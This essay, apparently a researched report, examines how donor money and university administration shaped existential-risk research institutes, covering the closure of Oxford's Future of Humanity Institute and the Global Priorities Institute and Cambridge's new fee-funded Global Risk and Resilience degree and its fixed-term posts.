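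Defenders of the donors can point out that the ideas predate Open Philanthropy. Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002, and FHI spent its first decade on money from academic funders, an insurer and James Martin. Open Philanthropy could still have affected which views grew. By 2021, Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, against 24 for a paper proposing an alternative framework. The comparison is imperfect, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, because one of Bostrom's papers had been out for nearly two decades and the alternative for three years.

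Other funders shape research too. EU money led FHI to work on human enhancement, and Amlin's money led it to work on insurance models. Research councils send philosophy proposals to philosophers for review, and those philosophers have their own ideas about what is worth studying. Effective-altruist donors differ in the share of the money they provide. A scholar who disappoints the Leverhulme Trust can apply to the AHRC, but few funders outside effective altruism would have paid for a whole institute like FHI.

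The donors also funded GPI, which employed critics of longtermism. David Thorstad, a philosopher and research fellow there, wrote several papers against common arguments for giving priority to existential risk. One of them, "High Risk, Low Reward", argues against the idea that a greater danger makes prevention more valuable. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth the same. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity will survive four more centuries on average, and halving the risk in this century alone raises the average to 4.5. If the risk is only 1 per cent a century, halving this century's risk raises the average from 99 to 99.5, the same gain of half a century. Reducing today's risk has enormous value only if later centuries will be much safer, which requires a separate argument.

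Thorstad's argument is a real challenge to the case for the field, and it came from GPI, which depended on Open Philanthropy for millions of pounds. The donor gave GPI five more grants after 2020, so it evidently did not insist on agreement. General support may have helped, because GPI could choose its fellows without asking the donor to approve each paper. But Thorstad uses the longtermists' own method of comparing expected values under stated assumptions. Cremer and Kemp wanted to change the methods as well, and the donor's tolerance of Thorstad doesn't prove it would tolerate critics like them. Richard Pettigrew's Leverhulme grant shows that a critic of longtermism can also find money outside the movement, though he already had a professorship.

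Better evidence could settle much of this. Open Philanthropy could have outside experts score its old applications, including rejected ones, without telling them who applied or what it decided. If high-scoring critics of longtermism were rejected more often than supporters with similar scores, that would be strong evidence of bias. An anonymous survey could ask researchers whether they had dropped or softened a paper for fear of losing funding, and compare those who relied on effective-altruist donors with those in permanent posts. Another study could compare what happened to the contracts of fellows who published criticism with what happened to those of colleagues with similar records.

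None of these tests would count people who never applied because they expected to be rejected. They might be the largest group affected. To find them, researchers would have to survey ordinary philosophy and politics departments for people who once considered studying existential risk but chose something else.

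## 2020 to 2024: the closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, when it had about 40 staff and was running out of desk space. It closed less than five years later, with a large part of its biggest grant unspent. The dates below come from Sandberg's final report, the institute's closure notice and Ough's history.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | FHI's offices are at their fullest |
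| 2020 | The Faculty of Philosophy freezes FHI's hiring and fundraising |
| 2021 | FHI's largest team, on the governance of AI, leaves the university |
| August 2021 | Owen Cotton-Barratt, head of the Research Scholars Programme, resigns |
| June 2022 | Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, leaves, with staff numbers back at their 2017 level |
| January 2023 | Bostrom apologises for a racist email from 1996, and the university suspends him |
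| August 2023 | The university clears Bostrom and he returns to work |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reports that it was occasionally relaxed after negotiation. But FHI could no longer count on replacing people who left or taking in a new group of research scholars. Ough says the university imposed the freeze, while Sandberg and the closure notice attribute it to the faculty. The pandemic might explain a temporary freeze in 2020, but not one that was still restricting FHI two years later.

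Allan Dafoe had set up FHI's governance team in 2017. It became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and according to Sandberg it left "to escape bureaucratic restrictions" that the faculty's administration had imposed. No other account here gives this motive, and the team may have had other reasons. It was FHI's largest team, so its departure probably explains a good part of the fall in staff numbers by 2022.

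### What each side has said

The Faculty of Philosophy has not published its reasons for the freeze, the decision on contracts or the closure. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided, "after such consideration", to close FHI. The spokesperson recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work.

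In a statement to the Guardian, quoted by the Oxford Times, Bostrom described a growing "pressure to conform" and "a death by bureaucracy". He pointed out that the institute was housed in a philosophy faculty, though most of its researchers were by then not philosophers. He later told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted him, but it answered Ough's detailed questions with only the spokesperson's statement.

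Sandberg's account is the most detailed. He had worked at FHI since 2006 and wrote of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but admitted that his history was neither unbiased nor complete. Ough interviewed more widely, but mostly people on FHI's side. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that the freezes were meant to throttle FHI's work, and the faculty's chair declined to comment. FHI's website recommends Ough's history, which appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine that receives money from Open Philanthropy, but he also reports a good deal of criticism of FHI.

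*The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of Ough's 2025 book, adds some detail about FHI but no fuller explanation from Oxford. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure what the faculty did but much less sure of its reasons.

### The money FHI could not spend

In the early 2010s FHI found four people it wanted to hire but could afford only one. By 2020 it was instead unable to spend a large part of the three-year grant Open Philanthropy had made in July 2018. Sandberg attributes this to the faculty, which had limited administrative capacity for hiring and later stopped the hiring altogether.

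The three years were due to end in mid-2021. If the faculty's freeze began in late 2020, it covered less than a year of that period, so much of the money probably went unspent because FHI had already been hiring more slowly than its donor's funding allowed.

FHI's cost per researcher in 2014 was £55,000. At that rate, one year's share of the full £13.3 million grant would have paid for about 80 people, twice as many as the institute ever had. Even at £80,000 each, it would have paid for 55. Some of the money was for costs other than salaries, and other funders were already paying for some of the 40 staff. To spend anything close to the full sum, FHI would have had to make many more appointments, which needed the faculty's approval.

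Because more than half of the grant depended on hiring, a delay in the faculty's office could deprive FHI of income as well as staff. Open Philanthropy never committed roughly £4 million of the grant, and Sandberg doesn't say how much of the committed money was also left unspent.

More donations could not solve this problem. In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded another $3.1 million to the Research Scholars Programme, while the freeze covered new scholars. Jan Kulveit, an FHI researcher who had led a project to forecast the first wave of COVID-19, wanted to produce longer-range forecasts for the whole world. According to Ough, Kulveit had an offer of philanthropic money, but the university found it too difficult to accept, partly because he would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

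### 308 emails

After both the funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI still needed 308 emails to get the money into its account within the faculty. At five minutes an email, that is almost 26 hours of work. One of FHI's administrators turned the figure into a joke unit called "the Oxford". Sandberg gives only this one case, and people tend to remember the worst cases, so it isn't a guide to the average grant. But paperwork on this scale could easily make a small grant not worth taking.

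Senior posts for people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty were harder still, and Sandberg calls them "nearly impossible to arrange". He doesn't explain why, but a philosophy faculty may have had no good way to judge a senior biologist and little reason to want one. The difficulty was a serious restriction for an institute working on pandemics and AI. FHI also struggled to hire anyone who had not come through the usual postdoctoral jobs at elite universities, which he says sometimes stopped it from appointing people from under-represented groups.

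Bostrom told Ough that the difference was cultural. He described the faculty as thinking in terms of appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and, when that person retires 40 years later, appointing someone else to teach the same subject. FHI wanted to move people and money between subjects as its ideas changed. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought the faculty wanted well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world".

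The faculty had its own complaints about FHI, whose staff used Gmail instead of the university's Outlook system and travelled without risk assessments. The faculty once ended up paying the monthly charges on a SIM card that FHI had bought for a visitor and forgotten to cancel. These were small matters, but the faculty had to answer for FHI's staff and had no obvious share in the benefits when FHI moved quickly.

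### Short contracts under a freeze

FHI offered contracts of two or three years because, Sandberg explains, firing people at Oxford is "basically impossible". This policy made the institute easy to shrink. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), a personal post, Sandberg concedes that the policy was "not great career-wise". He thinks it kept opportunists away, but adds that it "really bit us once we could not hire".

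An institute with as much staff turnover as FHI could not survive long without hiring. Suppose it had 40 staff on three-year contracts with evenly spaced end dates, and extended 30 per cent of the contracts as they expired, the rate Sandberg estimates. It would have to replace about nine people a year to stay the same size. If it could extend contracts but not hire, it would have 31 staff after one year, 21 after two and 12 after three, without the faculty dismissing anyone. The actual decline differed from this example because the freeze had exceptions, some staff resigned and a whole team left.

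Sandberg says FHI lost its lead researchers and especially its junior ones because of the freeze. It also lost administrators. According to Ough, Singh had sometimes worked 22-hour days, and when she left, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered only a fraction of her hours. FHI's difficulties with paperwork must have worsened after that. Bostrom told Ough that he had expected the faculty to "let us bleed out" and that the formal closure was a relief.

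### What FHI admits it got wrong

In a section of his history called "Where we failed", Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics and social ties to build a stable relationship with the faculty. He says it made several "serious missteps" with other parts of the university because it misjudged how they would take a message. He recommends finding "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders", which suggests that FHI had too few. He also thinks FHI kept the informal habits of a small group for too long and "somewhat failed" to develop a structure that suited its size.

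Former colleagues were more specific about who was responsible. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Cotton-Barratt had shared the letter with staff and some of the institute's allies, and it then reached the faculty, though not through him. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well-meaning but "set us back administratively by about a year".

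Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's former manager, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" while he was there. Carla Zoe Cremer, the former FHI scholar who had criticised the field with Luke Kemp, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was a good quality in a philosopher but not in someone running an institute in a "deeply political" setting.

FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to the university's vice-chancellor. FHI staff told Ough that this was poorly received. Hearing from a donor how to govern the institute may well have made the university more determined to govern it.

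### Did donor money cost FHI its standing?

At the institute's farewell in an Oxford pub, Toby Ord said its closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One possible cause was its new wealth. Large gifts with fewer conditions let FHI care less about impressing academic philosophers, which might have left it well funded but with little support in the faculty.

The timing gives this explanation some support. FHI won its record donation in July 2018, and several of its staff told Ough that relations worsened that year. In 2019 the staff listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document. One of them told Ough that many entries were some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze, which the faculty had not yet imposed. However, the faculty also got a new chair in 2018, so it is unclear from the timing whether the money or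 the new chair made the difference.

Other dates fit this explanation less well. Ó hÉigeartaigh was managing FHI in 2014, two years before Open Philanthropy's first direct grant, so at least some of the friction he describes came before the large donations. FHI also had conventional academic support when the freeze began, since Bostrom's ERC grant ran from 2015 until about that time. GPI, in the same faculty and with the same main donor, outlived FHI, so donor money alone was evidently not enough to make the faculty want to close an institute.

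The growth that the money paid for is a more likely problem. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where odd fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole and could not enlarge it without upsetting the neighbours. An institute that ignores the rules is a nuisance even when it is small, and with 40 staff it can take up much of a faculty office's time.

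Who paid for that time may also have mattered. If Oxford still waived full economic costing on FHI's philanthropic posts, as it usually had in 2014, each new appointment gave the faculty more work without the money to cover it, and a shortage of "operational bandwidth" would be predictable. If Open Philanthropy paid overheads in full, the faculty could have hired more administrators. It is unclear which arrangement applied, which makes it hard to judge whether the faculty's complaint was reasonable.

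### Did FHI depend on its host more than on any donor?

The unspent grant is the best evidence that FHI depended more on its faculty than on its donors. Donors were still offering money in 2020 and 2021, and Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn its support, but FHI shrank because the faculty had become less willing to hire people and accept money on its behalf.

FHI's attempts to gain more independence also show how much it depended on Oxford's consent. Senior staff considered joining one of the university's colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, or having a chief executive manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. None of these plans succeeded. Ough reports that FHI staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics, but not whether it did. The appeal to the vice-chancellor is stronger evidence of this dependence, because FHI did not get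 the autonomy it wanted even with the backing of the donor behind the largest gift in the faculty's history.

FHI could have left Oxford, however. Its governance team left in 2021 and went on to what Sandberg called "great success". Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The staff stayed partly because they valued the connection with Oxford, whose name presumably helped them recruit people and get a hearing from governments. Leaving would have freed FHI from needing the faculty's consent, but it would also have meant giving up that name and probably depending even more heavily on donors.

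This explains how FHI declined better than it explains why the faculty withdrew its support. "Operational bandwidth" may be the true reason, but within four months of the closure Oxford announced a new Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty. Ough's view that the university designed the lab to replace FHI is a guess, and the lab might need far less administration than FHI did. Still, the faculty had some capacity for this kind of work and chose to use it for other researchers.

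### Did its own people bring FHI down?

The best-known embarrassment came too late to explain the freeze. In 1996, when he was 23, Bostrom wrote to an online mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. After learning that Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, had found the email, Bostrom published it himself in January 2023 with an apology that called it "disgusting". Some people inside and outside FHI thought the apology made things worse. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism.

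The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated him and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. By the time the email became public, the freeze had lasted more than two years and staff numbers had already fallen to their 2017 level. Cotton-Barratt's letter and the collapse of FTX also came after the freeze began, so neither they nor the email can have caused it.

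The email could still have influenced the decision on contracts, which the faculty made within months of Bostrom's return. Bostrom asked the university whether the incident had contributed to the closure, and by his account it said no. That denial is second-hand, and the university had good reason to avoid the subject. The suspension harmed FHI more directly, because when staff asked about the institute's future, the university would discuss it only with the director it had suspended. Ough does not say when the rescue plans failed, but FHI spent about seven of its last sixteen months without a leader who could negotiate.

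FHI's long-standing neglect of its host faculty is a more likely cause than the email. Several people who admired the institute describe this neglect, and at least some of it goes back to 2014 or earlier. It explains why FHI did worse than GPI under the same faculty. But FHI behaved this way for years without a freeze, so something else must have contributed. That was probably its growth after 2018, when it needed the faculty's cooperation for far more appointments and grants but had done too little to earn it. If so, FHI might have survived under a more diplomatic director, even with the same donors, or under the same director with fewer staff. The faculty may also have had reasons it has not made public.

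### What permanent posts would have changed

Permanent posts would have slowed FHI's decline. A freeze does not end a permanent contract, so a core of senior researchers could have stayed without the faculty renewing their contracts. Instead, a single decision in late 2023 covered all the remaining staff. If that decision applied to Sandberg, he was still on a fixed-term contract after almost 18 years.

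The redundancy procedure would also have made it harder for the university to act without giving reasons, at least to the people losing their jobs. A researcher with a permanent post in the faculty who taught its students might have become the kind of bridgebuilder Sandberg recommends. FHI's staff had no teaching duties, which gave them time to think but fewer chances to be useful to the philosophers around them.

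Even if FHI's staff had held permanent posts, they would still have needed the faculty's approval to hire a colleague or accept a donation. Research scholars would still have left after two years, so a hiring freeze would have emptied their programme just as fast. Permanent posts would not have prevented a closure either, and a closure can itself be grounds for redundancy. FHI's professors might have kept their jobs in the faculty even if the institute closed.

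With an endowment, FHI would also have had to be much smaller, because at £2.5 million a post, the whole £13.3 million would have paid for only five. The faculty would still have had to agree to create those posts, and it would have had a large say in who got them. Since it was almost impossible to arrange a senior appointment from another discipline, most would probably have gone to philosophers, even though most of FHI's researchers were not philosophers. An endowment would at least have solved the problem of the unspent money, because Oxford would have held all of it from the start. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding and funding with fewer restrictions on topic are worth more than "big funding".

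## 2023 to 2026: Cambridge ties new posts to a master's degree

In 2024, Cambridge gave CSER a master's degree to teach. Oxford closed FHI the same year, and could do so without leaving students partway through a course because FHI taught no degree.

In 2023 Cambridge launched the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses CSER, CFI and the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence, according to CSER. The new degree is an MPhil (a one-year master's course) in Global Risk and Resilience. The General Board, which oversees academic policy at Cambridge, approved it on the recommendation of the Faculty of Philosophy's degree committee, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Regulations for Examinations* (2024). Cambridge philosophers thus supported a degree in this subject a few months after Oxford philosophers had closed an institute for it, although recommending a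 course is a much smaller commitment than hosting 40 researchers.

The course covers AI, nuclear and geopolitical risks, pandemics, and disasters. It takes nine months full-time or 21 months part-time, and Cambridge accepts applicants from any discipline. CSER has described it as the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies, but the degree's name uses "global risk" instead, perhaps because that term means more to employers.

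### What the job notices offered

On 17 July 2024, two weeks before the university announced that it had approved the degree, CSER (2024) first advertised two assistant professorships to lead the course. It advertised them again in September, so the first attempt may not have filled both. In the September notice, CSER (2024) told applicants that it would review the funding after three years "with a view to making the positions permanent" if the degree could sustain itself. Other posts followed on different terms.

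| Post | Advertised | Funding | Prospect of permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two assistant professors | July and September 2024 | 4 years | Review after 3 years; depends on the degree |
| Director | November 2024 | 1 year | Depends on the degree |
| Teaching associate | April 2025 | 3 years | None mentioned |
| Assistant professor | December 2025 | 3 years | None mentioned |
| Teaching associate | August 2026 | 3 years | None mentioned |

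The two original assistant professors, both hired by April 2025, have the best terms. If they started early that year, their review will come in early 2028, when two full-time classes will have finished and a third will be about halfway through. If the review goes badly, they will have about a year to find other jobs.

Outsiders will learn little about these conditions from the holders' titles. An assistant professor who completes probation becomes an associate professor. Probation depends on the holder's own performance, but a permanent contract depends on the degree's finances. Someone could pass probation, publish well and still lose the job because too few students enrolled. For a time, CSER could have two associate professors whose funding was about to run out. American readers could easily misunderstand their position, because an American tenure review normally judges the scholar's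 work.

British law may help them a little. After four years, Cambridge would have to justify giving either of them another fixed-term contract. It could not easily cite limited external funding, because student fees are the university's own income.

The third assistant professorship is less secure. The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025) offered three years of funding, with no mention of a review. The duties, which include designing and teaching core modules, are much the same as in the 2024 notice. Cambridge later moved the closing date from 18 January to 8 February 2026, and it is unclear who got the job.

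A three-year contract also makes it harder to win research money. Under the AHRC's rule, someone on a three-year contract could lead a three-year project only if it began on their first day, unless the university promised an extension. Holders of the four-year posts have twelve months to win such a grant, while also designing a new course.

### A director for one year

Support from the Future of Life Institute let CSER appoint Matthew Connelly, already a professor at Columbia University in New York (CSER, 2023), as director for five years from July 2023. He left after about eighteen months to become a vice dean at Columbia.

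The advertisement for his successor, CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offered a one-year contract from January 2025, full-time or part-time. It described the post as interim, to allow time to make the case for a permanent directorship if the degree succeeded. The new director also had to raise funds, develop projects and "secure longevity for the Centre within the University". That is a lot to ask of someone on a one-year contract, because a large grant can take most of a year to win and a donor may want to know who will be there to spend it.

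CSER also offered the job as a secondment, in which another employer lends an employee and usually keeps their old job open. These terms favour candidates who already have a permanent post. S. M. Amadae, who became director in March 2025, is a political scientist with tenure at the University of Helsinki, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's profile *Sonja Amadae*. Having tenure there would fit a secondment, but the profile does not mention one.

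The same profile lists her as "Professor of International and Global History", which was Connelly's field at Columbia. The title is probably left over from his entry, so it is poor evidence that she holds a Cambridge chair. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Professor S. M. Amadae*, a 2026 version of the profile, still lists her as director but omits the history title. A one-year term would have ended in March 2026, so Cambridge must have extended her appointment or given her a longer one from the start. It is unclear which, or whether the directorship is any closer to becoming permanent.

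### Who got the teaching posts

According to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the original assistant professorships went to Charlotte Hammer, who studies infectious diseases and health security, and Alexandru Marcoci, who studies how AI affects social and democratic institutions. FHI had found it nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments outside philosophy. Hammer's post is junior, but it suggests that Cambridge's new institute can hire across disciplines more easily than a philosophy faculty.

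Marcoci also directs the degree. He has been a UKRI policy fellow since 2025, working with the government department for science and technology, according to the University of Cambridge's *Dr Alexandru Marcoci*.

The teaching associates have a more limited role. CSER (2025) first advertised for one with a PhD to help teach the core modules, supervise students and mark their work. In August 2026, the University of Cambridge advertised for another, who would also lead an elective module. The second post could be an addition to the staff or a replacement for someone who left early.

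### How many students would pay for a post?

The assistant professorship advertised in December 2025 has a salary of £47,389 to £59,966. The following example estimates how many students would cover it, on these assumptions:

- The employer's pension and national insurance payments add 25 per cent to the salary, so the post costs between £59,236 and £74,958 a year.
- Fees are the same as for another Cambridge MPhil, in Population Health Sciences. For October 2026 the University of Cambridge charges £15,672 to home students and £43,296 to international students.
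- Every student is full-time and pays the whole fee.
- The centre keeps a quarter, half or three-quarters of each fee, and the university uses the rest for buildings, admissions and central services.

| Share of fees the centre keeps | Home students needed | International students needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16 to 20 | 6 to 7 |
| 50% | 8 to 10 | 3 to 4 |
| 75% | 6 to 7 | 2 to 3 |

The share of fees that the centre keeps matters more than the fee itself. Postgraduate Search, a course-listing site, gives a home fee of £19,674 for the MPhil run by the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence. At that price, seven or eight home students would be enough for a centre that kept half the fees.

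Half the fee may be too generous an estimate of what home students contribute to new posts. The university spent about £17,000 on each undergraduate in 2022–23, excluding the fee it passed to the colleges, according to the Cambridge University Reporter's *Notices* (2024). If a master's student cost as much, a home fee of £15,672 would leave nothing for a new post, while an international fee would leave about £26,000. This comparison overstates the problem because the average includes laboratory sciences and presumably some of the academic pay that the master's fee is meant to cover. Even so, the degree's finances probably depend heavily on international students.

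Paying for the whole teaching team would take a larger class. If the team were three assistant professors in the middle of the salary range and one teaching associate on £42,000, it would cost about £254,000 a year with the same 25 per cent added. If the centre keeps half the fees and the class is evenly split between home and international students, 18 students would cover that. Adding a director on an assumed salary of £90,000 raises the number to about 25, or about 50 if the centre keeps only a quarter of the fees.

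Salaries also rise, so fees or student numbers have to grow to keep the same staff. The pay range for the third assistant professor was about 4 per cent higher than the range in the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* (2024), fifteen months earlier.

It is unclear how many students enrolled in 2025 or 2026, so nobody outside the university can yet say whether the degree covers its costs. One encouraging sign is that the December 2025 notice described the course as "popular", though the notice was written to recruit. Another is the change in the application deadline. Cambridge took applications for the first intake until the end of April, five months before the course began, but the deadline for October 2027 entry is 8 December 2026. This suggests that the university doesn't expect to need late applicants, though it may have chosen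 the earlier date for convenience, because it matches the funding deadline.

The University of Cambridge is also recruiting for a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, with the first students due to start in October 2027. The university seems confident in the subject, but each student will need years of supervision, and many may need someone else to pay their fees.

### Who pays until the fees do?

None of the job notices names the source of the money for the first three or four years. The university may have advanced it against future fees. It may also have come from the Future of Life Institute, since Connelly left with about three and a half years of his term remaining, but it is unclear whether CSER could keep any unspent money or use it for other staff.

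If a donor did pay, four years of the post at £100,000 a year would have cost £400,000, whereas endowing a junior post takes about £2.5 million. If fees then cover the post, the donor will have helped to make it permanent for less than a sixth of the price of an endowment, which is more than most gifts achieve. Otherwise, the donor will have paid for another fixed-term post.

The arrangement shifts risk from the university to the assistant professors. A university that endows a chair commits to it permanently before knowing whether anyone wants to study the subject. Cambridge can wait for three years of enrolment figures before deciding whether to keep its original assistant professors, who have to build the course without knowing whether they can stay.

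### CFI after the Leverhulme grant

CFI faces a similar problem. Its ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust was worth an average of £1 million a year across four universities. The centre launched in October 2016, according to Huw Price, who co-founded CSER and directed CFI. The grant ends in October 2026 if the ten years ran from the launch, or ended in late 2025 if they ran from the award.

It is unclear what has replaced it. The only funder named in a profile of CFI by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy is Leverhulme. But CFI has hired two assistant professors of its own: Dorian Peters, who works on the ethical design of technology, and Lucius Caviola, who studies the psychology and social effects of AI. The Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence also hired two. All three centres recruited teaching staff at about the same time, so the hiring was probably planned for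 the whole institute and not just to rescue CSER.

Income from teaching could pay to keep some of CFI's staff, but it would be unlikely to replace the grant. On the same assumptions about fees, with an even mix of students and half the money going to the centre, CFI would need 34 students to receive £500,000 a year for research, even if it spent none of that money on teaching them.

### Fees instead of donors

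The main attraction of fee income is that no donor controls it. A researcher whose salary comes from fees can criticise Open Philanthropy or longtermism without worrying about the next grant. If Cambridge makes the posts permanent, the holders could also lead research-council projects without first asking for a contract extension.

The degree also gives CSER some protection against sudden closure. A part-time student who starts in October 2027 will not finish until the summer of 2029, so Cambridge could not end the course abruptly without letting that student down. The university could still move the teaching to other departments and close the centre, but it would have to make arrangements that Oxford never needed to make for FHI.

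In return, CSER's staff give up some research time. According to the University of Cambridge, each student gets ten hours of individual supervision and attends at least 48 hours of seminars, plus an eight-hour course on methods for thinking about the future. The student also writes up to 24,500 words for assessment, including a dissertation of 12,000.

For a class of 20, that means 200 hours of supervision. If CSER runs eight elective modules of six hours each, all the classes take another 80 hours. Suppose every hour with students needs two more for preparation and reading drafts, and two examiners each spend four hours on every student's written work. The total is 1,000 hours a year, or about 60 per cent of a full-time job if a working year is 1,650 hours. Three assistant professors and a teaching associate sharing the work equally would spend 250 hours each, which leaves most of the year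 for other work. With 40 students, the total is 1,760 hours, more than a full-time job.

These figures leave out admissions, meetings and the work of creating the course, which is heaviest at the start. According to the 2024 notice, appointees would initially focus on designing the curriculum, though there would be "opportunity for research". That is a bad time for a fixed-term academic to lose research time, because another university will probably care more about publications than about a syllabus written for Cambridge.

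Fees also carry risks that grants do not. If CSER kept half the fees from a class of ten home and ten international students, it would receive about £295,000. If five fewer international students enrolled the following year, CSER would lose £108,000, more than the cost of an assistant professor at the top of the pay range. Five fewer home students would cost it £39,000. A change in visa rules could therefore do much more damage than a fall in British interest in the subject. Even after losing half its international students, though, CSER would keep almost two-thirds of its fee income, whereas a centre with one main donor can lose nearly everything when that donor leaves.

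Students may influence what CSER studies, as funders influenced FHI. If applicants want careers in government or insurance, the centre has a reason to hire more people who can teach disaster planning and fewer who work on the ethics of human extinction. So far this pressure seems weak. Elective topics follow the interests of the staff, and the job advertisement for the third assistant professor invited candidates who would bring a new area to the centre.

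The degree is unlikely to free CSER from donors altogether. The centre spent £801,000 in 2018–19, and on the same assumptions 55 students would bring in that much, before allowing for inflation. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* still invites gifts by credit card and direct debit, and CSER wanted its new director to be skilled in philanthropic fundraising. Donors could also pay for scholarships, in which case some of the degree's fees would depend on them too.

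## 2025 and 2026: a second Oxford closure, and who holds permanent posts

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, according to its *History of GPI*. FHI had closed fifteen months earlier. The GPI page describes the institute's papers, lectures and workshops at length and says the institute expects other researchers to continue parts of its work, but it gives no reason for the closure.

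Lack of money is one possible reason GPI closed. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant of June 2021 would have run out in about June 2025, a month before the closure, and its last known support for GPI dates from October 2023. But GPI also had other donors. It started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy, and two private philanthropists promised another £2 million between them. It is unclear whether the other donors were still giving in 2025.

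Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosophy professor, led GPI until 2022, when Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, took over. Some time after November 2024, Vivalt said that she had resigned for personal reasons and that Adam Bales, a philosopher at GPI, would be acting director. She acknowledged that funding had become harder to find, but said that GPI had never relied on Open Philanthropy as heavily as one might infer from the donor's list of grants.

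There was little outward sign of a planned closure at that point. In late November, eight months before it closed, the Global Priorities Institute (2024) published new research agendas for philosophy, economics and psychology. Vivalt said the agendas were mainly for researchers elsewhere, through whom she expected GPI to have most of its influence. They could therefore still be useful after GPI closed. Closing an institute is easier to justify if its work can continue at other universities, though GPI has not given this as its reason.

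### How GPI differed from FHI

Both institutes were almost certainly part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford's philosophy website listed Andreas Mogensen as GPI's assistant director and senior research fellow. That is only indirect evidence, but GPI's founding director also belonged to the faculty.

| | FHI | GPI |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Known size | About 40 staff at its peak | 15 full-time researchers in late 2021 |
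| Director | Bostrom, whose salary came from a project grant in 2014 | Greaves, an Oxford professor, then Vivalt, on leave from Toronto |
| Typical researcher | On a contract of two or three years | An early-career fellow without tenure |
| Hiring in late 2020 | Frozen | Four postdocs arrived and GPI recruited three more |
| Reason for closing | Lack of "operational bandwidth", by Bostrom's account | None given |

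GPI's publications were easier for other academics to judge. Its staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs*, *The Journal of Philosophy* and *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, which are among the most respected philosophy journals. Oxford University Press published four of the five books GPI lists. The economics record depended more on outsiders, because affiliates with jobs at other universities wrote the papers in *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*.

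The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also worked hard to win over other academics. It reports that 118 philosophers and 61 economists from outside GPI attended the three online workshops it held between December 2020 and June 2021, and that 48 of them presented research. FHI had also wanted to build a field, but Sandberg admits that it neglected its relations with the rest of the university.

GPI remained connected to effective altruism. In its plans for 2022, the institute worried about becoming too "ivory-tower" and wanted closer contact with people in the movement, which it considered an important source of recruits. It also shared a building with FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism. If the Faculty of Philosophy objected to these connections, it had as much reason to object to GPI as to FHI.

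### What the faculty allowed GPI to do

GPI was recruiting when FHI's hiring freeze began. Two economists and two philosophers joined it in autumn 2020. GPI hired three more philosophers through a recruitment round that autumn, and they arrived between August 2021 and January 2022. Open Philanthropy also paid its 2020 and 2021 grants to GPI through the university.

This is strong evidence that the faculty did not object to the donor itself. If it had wanted to keep effective-altruist money out of Oxford, it would hardly have frozen one institute while another in the same building took the money and hired people with it. The faculty may have approved some of GPI's posts before the freeze, but that would not explain the June 2021 grant.

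The difference may have been in what each institute asked of the faculty. With 15 researchers, GPI needed fewer appointments than FHI, and philosophers could easily assess many of the candidates. Greaves also had a faculty position that did not depend on GPI. She may have been the kind of "bridgebuilder" Sandberg wished FHI had had, but there is no account of what she did for GPI behind the scenes.

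GPI's relations with the university may have become more difficult by 2023, when Open Philanthropy began sending some of its support through a charity outside Oxford.

GPI also depended on a few administrators. In 2021 it began a project to measure its own progress, then paused it when its research manager resigned. FHI's paperwork had also suffered when Tanya Singh left. A university with spare staff could have covered for either of them, but universities have less reason to keep spare staff for an institute that may not last.

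Greaves's diplomacy and GPI's publications may have helped the institute outlast FHI, but they did not give it a permanent income. Vivalt had a job in Toronto and Greaves had one in Oxford, but the fellows whose contracts depended on GPI had to find new employers.

### A smaller group in London

Some of GPI's work has moved to the London School of Economics (LSE), where Mogensen leads a new Global Priorities Research Group. LSE says the group will study "ethical prioritisation" to help people and institutions decide how to use their resources.

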